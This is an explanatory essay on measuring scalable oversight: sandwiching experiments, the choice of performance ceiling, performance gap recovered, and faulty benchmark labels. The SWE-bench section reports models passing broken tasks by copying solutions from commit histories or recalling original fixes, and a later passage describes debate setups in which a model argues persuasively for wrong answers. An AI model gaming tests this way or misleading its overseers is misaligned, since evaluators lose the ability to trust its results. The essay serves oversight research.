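# Measuring AI performance when the best achievable result is unknown

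## What an expert contributes to an oversight experiment

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Researchers study it with experiments in which people try to get good work out of a model that is better than they are at some task. The results are hard to interpret unless somebody, usually an expert, knows how good the work could have been.

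*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) asks how people can get the best health advice from a language model that has learned more about illness than they have, and how they can tell whether it is "doing the best it can". Cotra's example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and whose training data included a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. She thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would, but when a user simply asked for advice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might.

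Health advice is what Cotra calls a "fuzzy" task, meaning that nobody can write down a rule that would serve as an adequate training signal. Go, by contrast, has rules that determine who won. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGoZero, probably makes moves that top players could not recognise as good, but enough training on wins and losses still brings out its full strength. With health advice, a person has to judge whether someone sick got the best available advice, and that person's medical knowledge limits how well they can judge.

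*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 study by researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute, is close to Cotra's example. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them what they would do in a written medical scenario, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Newsmax (2026) reported in *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* that the models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, while people using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The researchers calculated both percentages by scoring responses against answers that physicians supplied. The models are old by now, but a study like this would still need experts to supply the answers.

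### How sandwiching works

Cotra proposed studying the problem while experts can still outperform the models. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability at a task falls between that of two groups of people. Researchers look for ways to help the less capable group reach the same judgements as the more capable one. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had anticipated the idea in 2019.

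In three of the projects that Cotra sketched, researchers first train a model on demonstrations and feedback from experts, then try to match its performance using a process that non-experts can carry out. In one, the experts are software engineers and the non-experts are people who cannot code. Another uses specialists in economics or physics as the experts. A third uses translators, and the non-experts are people fluent in only one of the two languages.

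*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the sketch into a protocol involving non-experts, a model and experts. The non-experts understand the task and mean well, but lack some of the skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or check the model's work without help. The model has most or all of the skill but does not reliably apply it. The experts can judge the work and make an honest effort to do so.

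The non-experts work in an inner loop. They try to get the model to perform well using the technique under study, such as plain conversation or a staged debate in which the model argues both sides, and keep adjusting until they are convinced they have succeeded. The experts then examine the resulting model and compare it with one they have aligned under their own careful supervision. In an outer loop, the researchers revise the technique and have the non-experts repeat the exercise. The experiment ends when the researchers can say whether any technique of that kind is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures would be.

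The experts must not give any help until the inner loop is over, and Bowman and colleagues extend the ban to anything the experts have already written. In the health example, the non-experts cannot phone a doctor or open a medical textbook. They might ask the model the same question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay consistent and come with reasonable-sounding evidence, though this isn't guaranteed to work. The ban exists because sandwiching is meant as practice for questions on which nobody has written a textbook. A technique that relies on textbooks could do very well in medicine and be useless for those questions.

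The experts also check whether the non-experts' confidence is justified. The inner loop stops when the non-experts are satisfied, which may be too early. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that get the inner loop right on the first attempt, because no outside expert will be there to correct it on a task that no human has mastered.

An older meaning of "scalable oversight" makes it easy to overlook the expert's absence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term for making effective use of limited human oversight in training, whereas the 2022 definition concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A laboratory short of oversight can pay an expert to check a sample of the output, but paying for more expert time may not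 help if the system is better than every expert. Bodkin and colleagues also found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence for them still comes from experiments.

### Capable but misaligned

Comparing the non-experts' model with an expert-aligned one makes sense only if a model can answer badly for some reason other than inability. Bowman and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task if a small or moderate effort makes it perform well. That effort might be fine-tuning (further training on examples) or few-shot prompting (putting a few solved examples in the prompt), in either case with a moderate amount of high-quality data. They call a model *misaligned* on the task if it is capable in this sense but performs poorly when a user simply asks.

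This definition does not depend on motives. A chatbot that gives vague health advice because it learned from forum posts is misaligned if a moderate number of good examples from doctors would fix the vagueness. If they would not, the chatbot is incapable, and overseeing it better will not help patients.

Applying the definition requires experts, or answers they have already written, to supply high-quality data and to judge whether the model then performs well. Without that data and judgment, a weak answer is ambiguous, because a model that lacks the skill can produce exactly the same text as one that has it but does not use it.

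"Performs well" also presupposes a standard. A reader reviewing Cotra's post about twenty months after it appeared said that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, and expected more difficulty on tasks where what counts as good is itself in question. I don't think this is an objection to sandwiching on medicine or code, where the standard is fairly settled, but it does limit the kinds of task on which an expert's verdict can resolve disagreement about performance.

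### Three meanings of "ceiling"

A ceiling is the best performance achievable on a task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because "ceiling" can mean what experts score by themselves, what the model achieves under careful expert supervision, or the best any method could achieve with the same information.

These can be far apart. Suppose a test consists of 100 messages from patients, each with one right course of action. The model gets 60 right when a user simply asks. Lay people using the model with some oversight technique get 74. Doctors get 80 by themselves. After doctors have carefully trained and corrected it, the same model gets 88, since it combines their judgement with facts about rare diseases that none of them remembers. The best conceivable method would get 95, because in the remaining five messages the patient left out the symptom that mattered.

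How well did the lay people do? They gained 14 points, and the usual way to put such a gain in proportion is to divide it by the gain that was available:

share of gap closed = (achieved − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the starting point for measuring improvement, here the 60 that the model gets when a user simply asks. A technique that adds nothing scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The lay people's score depends on which ceiling the formula uses.

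| Ceiling | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors by themselves | 80 | 14/20 = 70% |
| The model under doctors' careful supervision | 88 | 14/28 = 50% |
| The best that any method could achieve | 95 | 14/35 = 40% |

Sandwiching compares the 74 that lay people got from the model with the 88 that doctors got from it. Because the model is the same, the gap reflects what the doctors could get out of it and the lay people could not. A comparison with the doctors' own 80 would mix the quality of the supervision with the difference between a model and a doctor. Nobody would know the 95 outside an invented example.

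The experts' own score can also be too high to use as the ceiling. Suppose a weaker model scores 60 when a user simply asks, and at most 74 however carefully the doctors train it. Lay people who get 74 out of this model have closed the whole gap, and better oversight cannot raise the score further. Anyone who used the doctors' own score of 80 as the ceiling would report that only 70% of the gap was closed, and would look for an improvement that isn't possible. Sandwiching experiments are especially prone to this mistake because they deliberately use tasks on which the experts are better than the model.

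In some published medical trials, the experts' own score is not an upper limit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which blinded experts graded 50 physicians' work on complex written cases. The median score was 74% for physicians with conventional resources and 76% for those who also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but the confidence interval for its lead over physicians with conventional resources was wide, from 2 to 30 percentage points. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, participants averaged 75% with traditional resources and 82% or 85% in two workflows that combined the clinician's assessment with the AI's. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the workflows' scores.

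Neither trial measured the ceiling that sandwiching needs, because the clinicians used the model as an aid and did not train and correct it until it did as well as it could. The results for the AI alone do suggest a minimum for that ceiling, since a careful supervisor can leave a model as it is if it is already doing well.

A study can adopt the protocol by name and still report its results on a different scale. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) treats the expert as an approximate upper bound on the alignment achievable under correct supervision. Its non-experts, mostly simulated by a language model, specify a website by answering a series of simple questions. An evaluator, also mostly a language model, then measures the share of intended requirements on a list that the finished document satisfies. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the supervised model,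 that share rose from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554 with the new method, a large gain. A score of 1 means the document satisfies every requirement, but a software professional working with the same model might not reach 1. Converting 0.554 into a share of the gap closed requires knowing the professional's score.

### What goes missing with the expert

With an answer key but no experts, an experiment can measure the floor and the achieved score in the formula, but not the ceiling. Bowman and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022, scoring their participants against recorded answers. In the invented example, the key is enough to show that the model got 60 right on its own and that the lay people got 74. But without an expert to supervise the model, nobody would find out that it could have reached 88.

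One can substitute the maximum score of 100 for the unknown best achievable score, which gives 14/40, or 35%. This is only a lower bound. If the model could score little higher than it already did, the true share could be anything up to 100%, and a researcher deciding whether to keep improving the technique would want to know where in that range it falls.

Without an answer key, researchers can't measure the achieved score or the floor either. Cotra discussed this case in an appendix on what lies beyond sandwiching, where she imagined a model better than every human at a fuzzy task such as picking stocks. Researchers would have no reference model trained on a reliable signal to compare it with. She was "very unsure" what checking would look like at that point, but she suggested some checks and thought methods that had worked in sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of still working.

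Two questions remain. How can anyone tell whether an output is satisfactory if nobody knows how good the result could have been? And if a technique raises scores on a task with known answers, does that show progress in overseeing AI on tasks with unknown answers?

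## Using labelled answers in place of experts

In their 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues knowingly relaxed the sandwiching protocol in two ways. They used recorded answers in place of experts, and they left the model as it was, so participants could talk to it but couldn't train it further or inspect its inner workings.

They concede that it is hard to say how satisfactory a result is without knowing the best achievable one, but they still hold that "incremental progress in this relaxed setting is nonetheless progress on the more general problem".

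### The case for labels

Much of the case is arithmetic. Suppose a model scores 60 by itself. With one oversight technique, people using it score 68, and with another they score 76 on the same questions. The second technique is better wherever the ceiling lies. It has also closed exactly twice as much of the gap, because the unknown ceiling *c* cancels:

[(76 − 60) / (c − 60)] ÷ [(68 − 60) / (c − 60)] = 16 / 8 = 2

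Researchers can therefore choose between techniques without knowing the ceiling. They need it only when deciding whether a technique is good enough to stop improving, and few researchers face that decision early in a research programme.

The ceiling also matters less as scores rise. A technique that takes the same model from 60 to 98 has gained 38 of at most 40 possible points, or at least 95%. If a labelled experiment went that well, nobody would need an expert to judge whether the result on that test was satisfactory.

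Experts are also expensive and sometimes disagree, and a team that had to consult them after every revision could make few revisions. Scoring against an answer key produces the same result each time, and other laboratories can use the same key. The key often contains expert judgement anyway, supplied in advance by whoever wrote the exam question. Bowman and colleagues present both relaxations as a way to begin, and expect researchers to drop them once it is clearer which techniques show promise.

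Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system scoring 80% on a test is probably better than one scoring 50%, but neither score means much on its own to someone who doesn't know how hard the questions were. Burden adds that people evaluate systems to predict how they will do outside the test. Even a correct ranking of techniques is a weak basis for that kind of prediction.

### The 2022 experiment

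The experiment used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU draws largely on practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many of its questions require knowledge that most people don't have. QuALITY tests comprehension of texts of about 5,000 words. A college-educated reader of English should be able to answer its questions after 15 to 30 minutes with the text, so the researchers made the task harder by allowing only five minutes.

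The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had fine-tuned to be helpful in conversation. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant, then a different 100 without it or any other outside help. Because the unassisted questions came second, anything the participants learned from the first set would make the assistant look less useful.

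After answering each question, the participants saw the recorded answer. The researchers did this to help them learn which strategies worked, but acknowledge that it departs from sandwiching, because nobody can provide correct answers to questions that are still open. The feedback doesn't seem to have taught the participants much, as their accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

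Without help, one person in the MMLU group scored 84%, while the others averaged 57%, and one in the QuALITY group scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. The researchers excluded both because they had beaten the model's best result, and sandwiching requires a model that outperforms unaided participants. The researchers couldn't entirely rule out cheating, but they suspected from their other dealings with the two that they had unusual talents for trivia and speed-reading. They also admit that excluding strong participants makes it harder to notice when the assistant doesn't help.

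The results below therefore cover four people per task. Accuracy is in per cent, and a lower calibration error means confidence matched accuracy more closely.

| Condition | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| People alone, team vote | 66.0 | 10 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Model, simply asked | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
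| Model, shown five solved examples | 61.9 | 4 | – | – |
| Model, best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| People with model, average | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |
| People with model, team vote | 78.0 | 18 | 86.0 | 11 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | – | 93.5 | – |

In the best-of-20 condition, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model answered from that attempt. On MMLU, its prompt also included five solved examples. The team vote multiplied the probabilities the four people gave each option and chose the one with the highest product, so somebody who was only guessing had no influence.

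People with the assistant beat the model's best result by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat their unassisted average by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. On MMLU, though, four people voting without AI scored 66.0, slightly more than the model's best result.

The participants' notes give some idea of where the gain came from. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic. Several asked for definitions before showing it the question, or put each option to it as a separate true-or-false claim. They reset the conversation in between, because the assistant tended to defend its earlier answers. On QuALITY they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the text for it.

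Bowman and colleagues do not claim that plain conversation will be enough to oversee more capable systems. They note that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on this kind of task. They also think the model probably contained more relevant knowledge than its answers revealed, and that stronger incentives or methods for inspecting its internal workings might have extracted it. If so, participants could have scored higher with the model's help, but we can't tell from the labels how much higher.

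### Confident and wrong

Labelled answers can be used quite well for one of the experts' tasks, checking whether the non-experts' confidence is justified. Participants gave each answer one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a guess among four options) to 100%. The calibration error is the average distance between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. For instance, if people were right on 39% of the answers they gave 42% confidence, the distance for that level would be 3 percentage points.

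The assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY the increase was about right, since people had underrated themselves when working alone. On MMLU, their average confidence with the assistant was about five points above their average accuracy.

The team votes were worse in this respect. On MMLU, the vote reached maximum confidence on 84 of the 100 questions and was right on 81% of them, so about 16 of its 22 wrong answers were given with maximum confidence. On QuALITY, it reached maximum confidence on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them, so about 11 of its 14 mistakes fell in that group. If the team had rechecked only its doubtful answers, it would have missed most of its errors.

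Bowman and colleagues print one conversation that went wrong in this way. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant asked for a general description, then reset the conversation and asked whether the answer was laissez-faire, then reset it again and asked whether it was authoritarian. The assistant called both claims false and at one point said the democratic group had been the most productive. The participant chose "democratic", but the recorded answer is "authoritarian". Asking separate true-or-false questions with a reset in between was among the strategies participants had found most useful, but here it helped make a false claim look well supported.

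Without an answer key, someone running the same session would have seen a careful participant give a plausible explanation, and would have had no warning that the participant's confidence was misplaced. The experiment is good evidence that labels can expose this problem. It is also evidence that the participants' satisfaction would have been a poor substitute for the labels.

### How much of the gap the participants closed

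On MMLU (the table's last row), the best result for the model alone was 65.6, the team with the assistant scored 78.0, and experts are estimated to score 90. The team therefore closed (78.0 − 65.6) / (90 − 65.6), or 51%, of the gap between the model alone and experts.

But the 90 was a conjecture by Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, about what a committee of experts might score. Bowman and colleagues knew of no measurements of people on MMLU apart from their own. The conjecture was also about experts answering without the model, whereas sandwiching compares the result with the same model under expert supervision. The team would have closed 64% of the gap if the model scored 85 under expert supervision, and 42% if it scored 95.

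Sampling error adds even more uncertainty. With 100 questions, a score of 78 has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the team's accuracy on MMLU as a whole could plausibly have been from 70 to 86. The next table combines the two uncertainties.

| Ceiling | Gap closed if the team's true score is 70 | If it is 78 | If it is 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 23% | 64% | over 100% |
| 90 | 18% | 51% | 84% |
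| 95 | 15% | 42% | 69% |
| 100 | 13% | 36% | 59% |

The margin of 8 points accounts for the random choice of questions but not for the choice of participants, and four other people might have used the assistant better or worse. The model's own score is more precise because the researchers tested it on the full validation set.

The choice of floor is also debatable. Sandwiching uses the model's score when a user simply asks it the question, which here is 57.2, and the team closed 63% of the distance from there to 90. Using the higher floor of 65.6 avoids crediting the people for a gain that automatic prompting could have produced, but the solved examples in that prompt gave the model a little expert help, which sandwiching would forbid.

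One of the excluded participants scored 84% on MMLU without the assistant. If that score was genuine, a ceiling of 85% for people working with the assistant looks rather low, because someone with that much knowledge could ignore the assistant and come within a point of it. But this is one person's score on 100 questions, so it is only weak evidence against the top row of the table.

The upper figure for QuALITY, 93.5, is better founded because it comes from people who answered the questions without the time limit. The model scored 66.9 and the team scored 86.0, which closed 72% of the gap between the model's score and the upper figure. The sampling margin is about 7 points, so the true share could be anywhere from under half of the gap to nearly all of it.

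None of this undermines the finding that people with the assistant did better than the model alone. On MMLU, the whole plausible range for the team's score is above the model's 65.6. But the experiment can't support a statement such as "conversation gets us halfway". Later experiments often report performance gap recovered (PGR), which uses the score of a model trained on true labels as the ceiling, so researchers don't have to guess what experts would score.

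### Wrong labels as a false ceiling

So far the argument has assumed that the recorded answers are right. If some are wrong, even a perfect overseer loses points. When a share *e* of the labels is wrong and nobody matches a wrong label by accident, the recorded score is

recorded score = (1 − e) × true score

If one label in ten is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 90%. This is also the conjectured expert score on MMLU, and we can't tell from the score alone whether the missing 10 points reflect hard questions or wrong labels. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU during their pilots, and its maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the main experiment.

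Three corrections in 2026 showed how large such errors can be, even in sets that specialists built with care. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the update of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the original 50 problems needed correction or removal.

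Benchmarks sometimes mark correct answers as wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with an error in its wording. Several models correctly answered the problem as written, but its author had intended a different answer. In another case the grading program had an error, and five model configurations gained a point when Epoch regraded their old answers.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy, compares scores from before and after the update. GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different reports and the second has a margin of about 7 points. The update corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which could raise the score this much only if the model now solved nearly all of the corrected ones, so differences between the runs may explain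 some of the rise. Even so, far fewer than 65 points of improvement were available above the old 35%.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs with automated tests, which software engineers had already screened for faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the models or the dataset caused the slowdown. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests require a function name that the description doesn't mention. In another, the description covers one bug, but the tests check for three.

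About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, were therefore faulty. If nobody could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models were already within three points of that, so the faulty tasks would account for much of the gap between their scores and 100%.

However, a model can exceed such a cap if it already knows details of the solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software, which named the parameter that the tests required. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements from memory.

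OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

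The best score on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 200 tasks are broken, sound ones make up only 72.6% of the set, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Models can also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Because errors can raise or lower scores, the effective ceiling is neither 100% nor the share of sound tasks, and it may differ from one model to the next.

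Labels with errors can still be useful for comparing models if the errors hurt every model alike. Digital Applied reports Epoch's finding that after FrontierMath was corrected, scores rose across the board but the models' ranking stayed similar. The coding benchmarks suggest that errors don't always affect models equally, because a model that remembers the original fix gains an advantage specifically on the faulty tasks. An oversight technique could gain the same undeserved advantage if it encouraged people to accept whatever the model recalls.

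Wrong labels are also more common among the questions that are most informative for an experiment. A technique shows its value on questions that the model gets wrong by itself, but the model appears to get some of these wrong only because the label is wrong. In OpenAI's first audit, more than half of the tasks that o3 struggled with had flaws. Bowman's participants saw the recorded label after each answer. If a label shown this way were wrong, participants might abandon a method that had just worked.

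Finding such errors takes expertise, so experts are still needed as auditors. Models now do part of that work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a notice from May 2026, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Earlier human reviews had suggested that roughly one in 20 needed correction, according to Digital Applied. Epoch still had people thoroughly review the flagged problems before it published new scores.

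### When models outgrow the test

In 2022 the model was roughly in the range that sandwiching requires, scoring between 57% and 66% on MMLU depending on the prompt, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, well above what the four participants had scored with their assistant a few months earlier. That December, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra. If that score is the floor and the conjectured 90% is the ceiling, the gap is zero and the share of it closed is undefined.

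Models also improved quickly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Rein and colleagues published in 2023 with oversight research in mind. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% with full access to the web, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts in the subject scored 65%, which was close to the ideal spacing. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored recruited experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the questions. Google reported 91.9% on that subset for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. A non-expert can now score very well on either set by copying the model's answers.

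After this point, labels still separate right answers from wrong ones, but they leave little room to measure improvement. Burden notes that two systems scoring 99% on a test may differ in ability if the test can't separate strong performers, and the same is true of two oversight techniques. If the model alone scores 92% and perhaps 5% of the labels are wrong, no technique can improve the score by more than about three points. An experiment with 100 questions would be too small to reliably tell techniques apart within that range.

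Harder questions help only for a time. When FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, none of the six models that Epoch tested solved even 2% of the problems. Digital Applied reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 was at about 88% on Tier 4. Models had overtaken people some time before. In a competition at MIT with about 40 strong undergraduates and experts, teams averaged 19% on a selection from the easier tiers. Harder questions also tend to have worse labels, because fewer people can check them. The set with the 42% error rate has problems that typically take a specialist several hours.

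Researchers can instead choose less informed overseers, as Bowman and colleagues did on a small scale by excluding their two best participants. This reliably keeps the overseer less capable than the model, but the model may still match or surpass the experts. If the model is nearly always right, an uninformed overseer does best by agreeing with it, and a high score is then little evidence of good oversight. These experiments need to compare the score the overseer and model achieve together with the score the model achieves alone.

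A third option is to restrict what the overseer can see. The five-minute limit on QuALITY created a gap between people and model without specialists, and the same kind of reader, given more time, set the upper figure of 93.5. The limit seems to restrict readers in practice. In earlier work, people with only 45 seconds to access the text could not answer reliably, so a quick keyword search is not enough.

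But a person short of time can still make spot checks that a person short of knowledge may be unable to make. The QuALITY participants could look up any particular claim in the text, though they couldn't check everything. On MMLU there was nothing to look up. This may partly explain why people with the assistant were better calibrated on QuALITY (an error of 7, against 12 on MMLU). If so, experiments with restricted access will tend to overstate how well techniques that rely on spot checks would work for an overseer who lacks the knowledge to make such checks.

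All three replies aim for a gap between the overseer, the model and the right answer. Researchers can also create a gap by making the model less trustworthy. Bowman and colleagues observe that a debate gives even a normally helpful model a reason to argue as persuasively as it can for a wrong answer. The overseer can then be misled on questions that the model would answer correctly if simply asked. The labels show how often this happened, and the model's score when simply asked gives a rough idea of how well a better overseer could have done with its help. However, the researchers have assigned the misleading behaviour, and a model that misleads for reasons of its own may do it differently.

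## Using a trained model as the ceiling

A team that has recorded answers but no experts can still measure a ceiling by training the model on those answers and measuring its performance. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) built an experiment at OpenAI around this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They also replaced the non-experts with a small language model that supervised a large one, so no people took part.

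The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a small model on half of a dataset, using the true labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its test score is the floor.
2. Have the weak supervisor label the other half, mistakes included, and train a large model (the student) on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on true labels. Its test score is the ceiling.
4. Compare the three scores on test questions with known answers.

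The comparison gives the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

This is the formula for the share of a gap closed, applied to two models. A PGR of 1, or 100%, means the student does as well as if it had been trained on the true labels.

A student can beat the model whose answers it learns to reproduce. Burns and colleagues reason that the student, a large model, has already picked up most of what the task requires from its general training. The labels only need to show it which task to do, and fairly inaccurate labels can do that. On this view, the ceiling measures "everything the strong model knows" about the task. It is the same kind of ceiling as the 88 that doctors got out of the model in the invented medical test.

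### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the training compute of the smallest. The PGR varied a lot between tasks. On 22 language datasets, which they converted to yes-or-no questions, it was above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors.

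The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of several chatbot replies people prefer. Developers use such predictions to train assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to real oversight. It also had the worst results, with a PGR that was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

Simple changes helped on some tasks. One was an extra term in the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Using models of intermediate size, each supervising the next, helped in chess but did little for the language tasks and nothing for reward modelling.

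### A student that beats its ceiling

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to stop students from learning their supervisors' mistakes. Their supervisor answered each maths problem ten times, and the first round of training used only problems on which enough of the answers agreed. The student from that round then answered the discarded problems. The second round added the student's consistent answers to the training set and started again from the original large model.

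In one experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters supervised one with 67 billion. The test was 500 problems from MATH, a fairly hard mathematics benchmark.

| Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 11.4% | 57 |
| Large model trained on true labels (ceiling) | 19.6% | 98 |
| Large model after both rounds (student) | 21.8% | 109 |

PGR = (21.8 − 11.4) / (19.6 − 11.4) = 10.4 / 8.2 = 127%

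The student could score 21.8%, above the 19.6% ceiling, because the ceiling measured the result of one training recipe rather than everything the large model could do. The student had two rounds of training on filtered problems, while the ceiling model had ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the recipe. A fairer ceiling would come from training on true labels with the same two-round recipe, and it might well exceed 21.8%.

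Burns and colleagues made this kind of correction in one case, reward modelling. They first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This also helps a model later trained on true labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same initial training. The PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20%.

Another of their experiments shows how much the ceiling can depend on the training method. On a subset of the language tasks, fine-tuning the large model on true labels gave an average accuracy of 82%. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, gave only 72% with true labels. If a supervisor scored 62% and its student 72%, the PGR would be 100% with the probe as the ceiling and 50% with the fine-tuned model as the ceiling.

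Luck probably also contributed to the 127%. With 500 problems, a score near 20% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the student beat the ceiling by 2.2 points. Both models were tested on the same problems, so the margin on the difference may be somewhat smaller. The student's 21.8% was also the highest score among the 20 filter settings that Shi and colleagues list for this test, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

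Shi and colleagues repeated the evaluation on a set of about 5,000 problems. The supervisor now scored 9.34%, the ceiling model 20.12% and the same student 20.9%, for a PGR of 107%. The PGR of a student from the first round fell from 119.5% to 98.5%. They attribute the lower PGRs to the supervisor's lower score, but that explains only a small part of the drop. Using 9.34% in the original calculation, with the other two scores unchanged, still gives 121%. Most of the drop came from the student's lead over the ceiling model shrinking from 2.2 points to 0.8.

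### Small gaps and moving floors

PGR divides by the gap between floor and ceiling, so when that gap is small, a small change in accuracy changes the ratio a lot. The four main experiments by Shi and colleagues show the range. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Models and test | Supervisor | Ceiling | Gap | Change in PGR per point of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4 | 75.7 | 27.3 | 3.7 points |
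| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 33.2 | 9.4 | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 12.2 points |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 80.4 | 5.6 | 18.0 points |

The best Llama 3 student scored 81.5% on GSM8K, about one point above the ceiling, for a PGR of 120.5%. With the wider DeepSeek gap, the same lead over the ceiling would have given 104%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the ceiling could easily be off by two points. A ceiling two points higher would reduce the student's PGR to 89%, and one two points lower would raise it to 188%.

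PGR is undefined when the supervisor matches the ceiling model, and misleading when the ceiling model does worse than the supervisor. If the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling model 79% and the student 81%, the student has beaten both, but its PGR is −100%. A student scoring 78% would have a PGR of +200%. This could happen in practice, because Burns and colleagues had datasets on which larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

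PGR is also a poor guide to how good the student is. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained the same large model under two supervisors on SciQ, a set of science questions. The ceiling was 93.4% both times. The student supervised by GPT-2, which scored 64.7%, reached 77.9%. The student supervised by a newer small model, which scored 83.8%, reached 88.1%. The PGRs were 46% and 45%, but the student with the slightly higher PGR made almost twice as many mistakes. Someone deciding whether to rely on a student's answers would care about its accuracy.

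PGR uses the small model's score as its floor, so it also doesn't show whether the large model would have done better without fine-tuning. This was the case in chess for some students with much weaker supervisors.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares the student with a large model trained directly on the limited set of true labels that the supervisor received. Anyone who has those labels could skip the supervisor, so if direct training gives the better model, a high PGR is no reason to use weak supervision.

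### Which data the ceiling model has seen

A ceiling model trained on one kind of data may be a poor reference for another. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preferences from a domain their training data did not cover. A method called ANCHOR was on average 0.11 points above the ceiling on familiar data, but on unfamiliar data it was 5.45 points below a model trained on true labels from the new domain.

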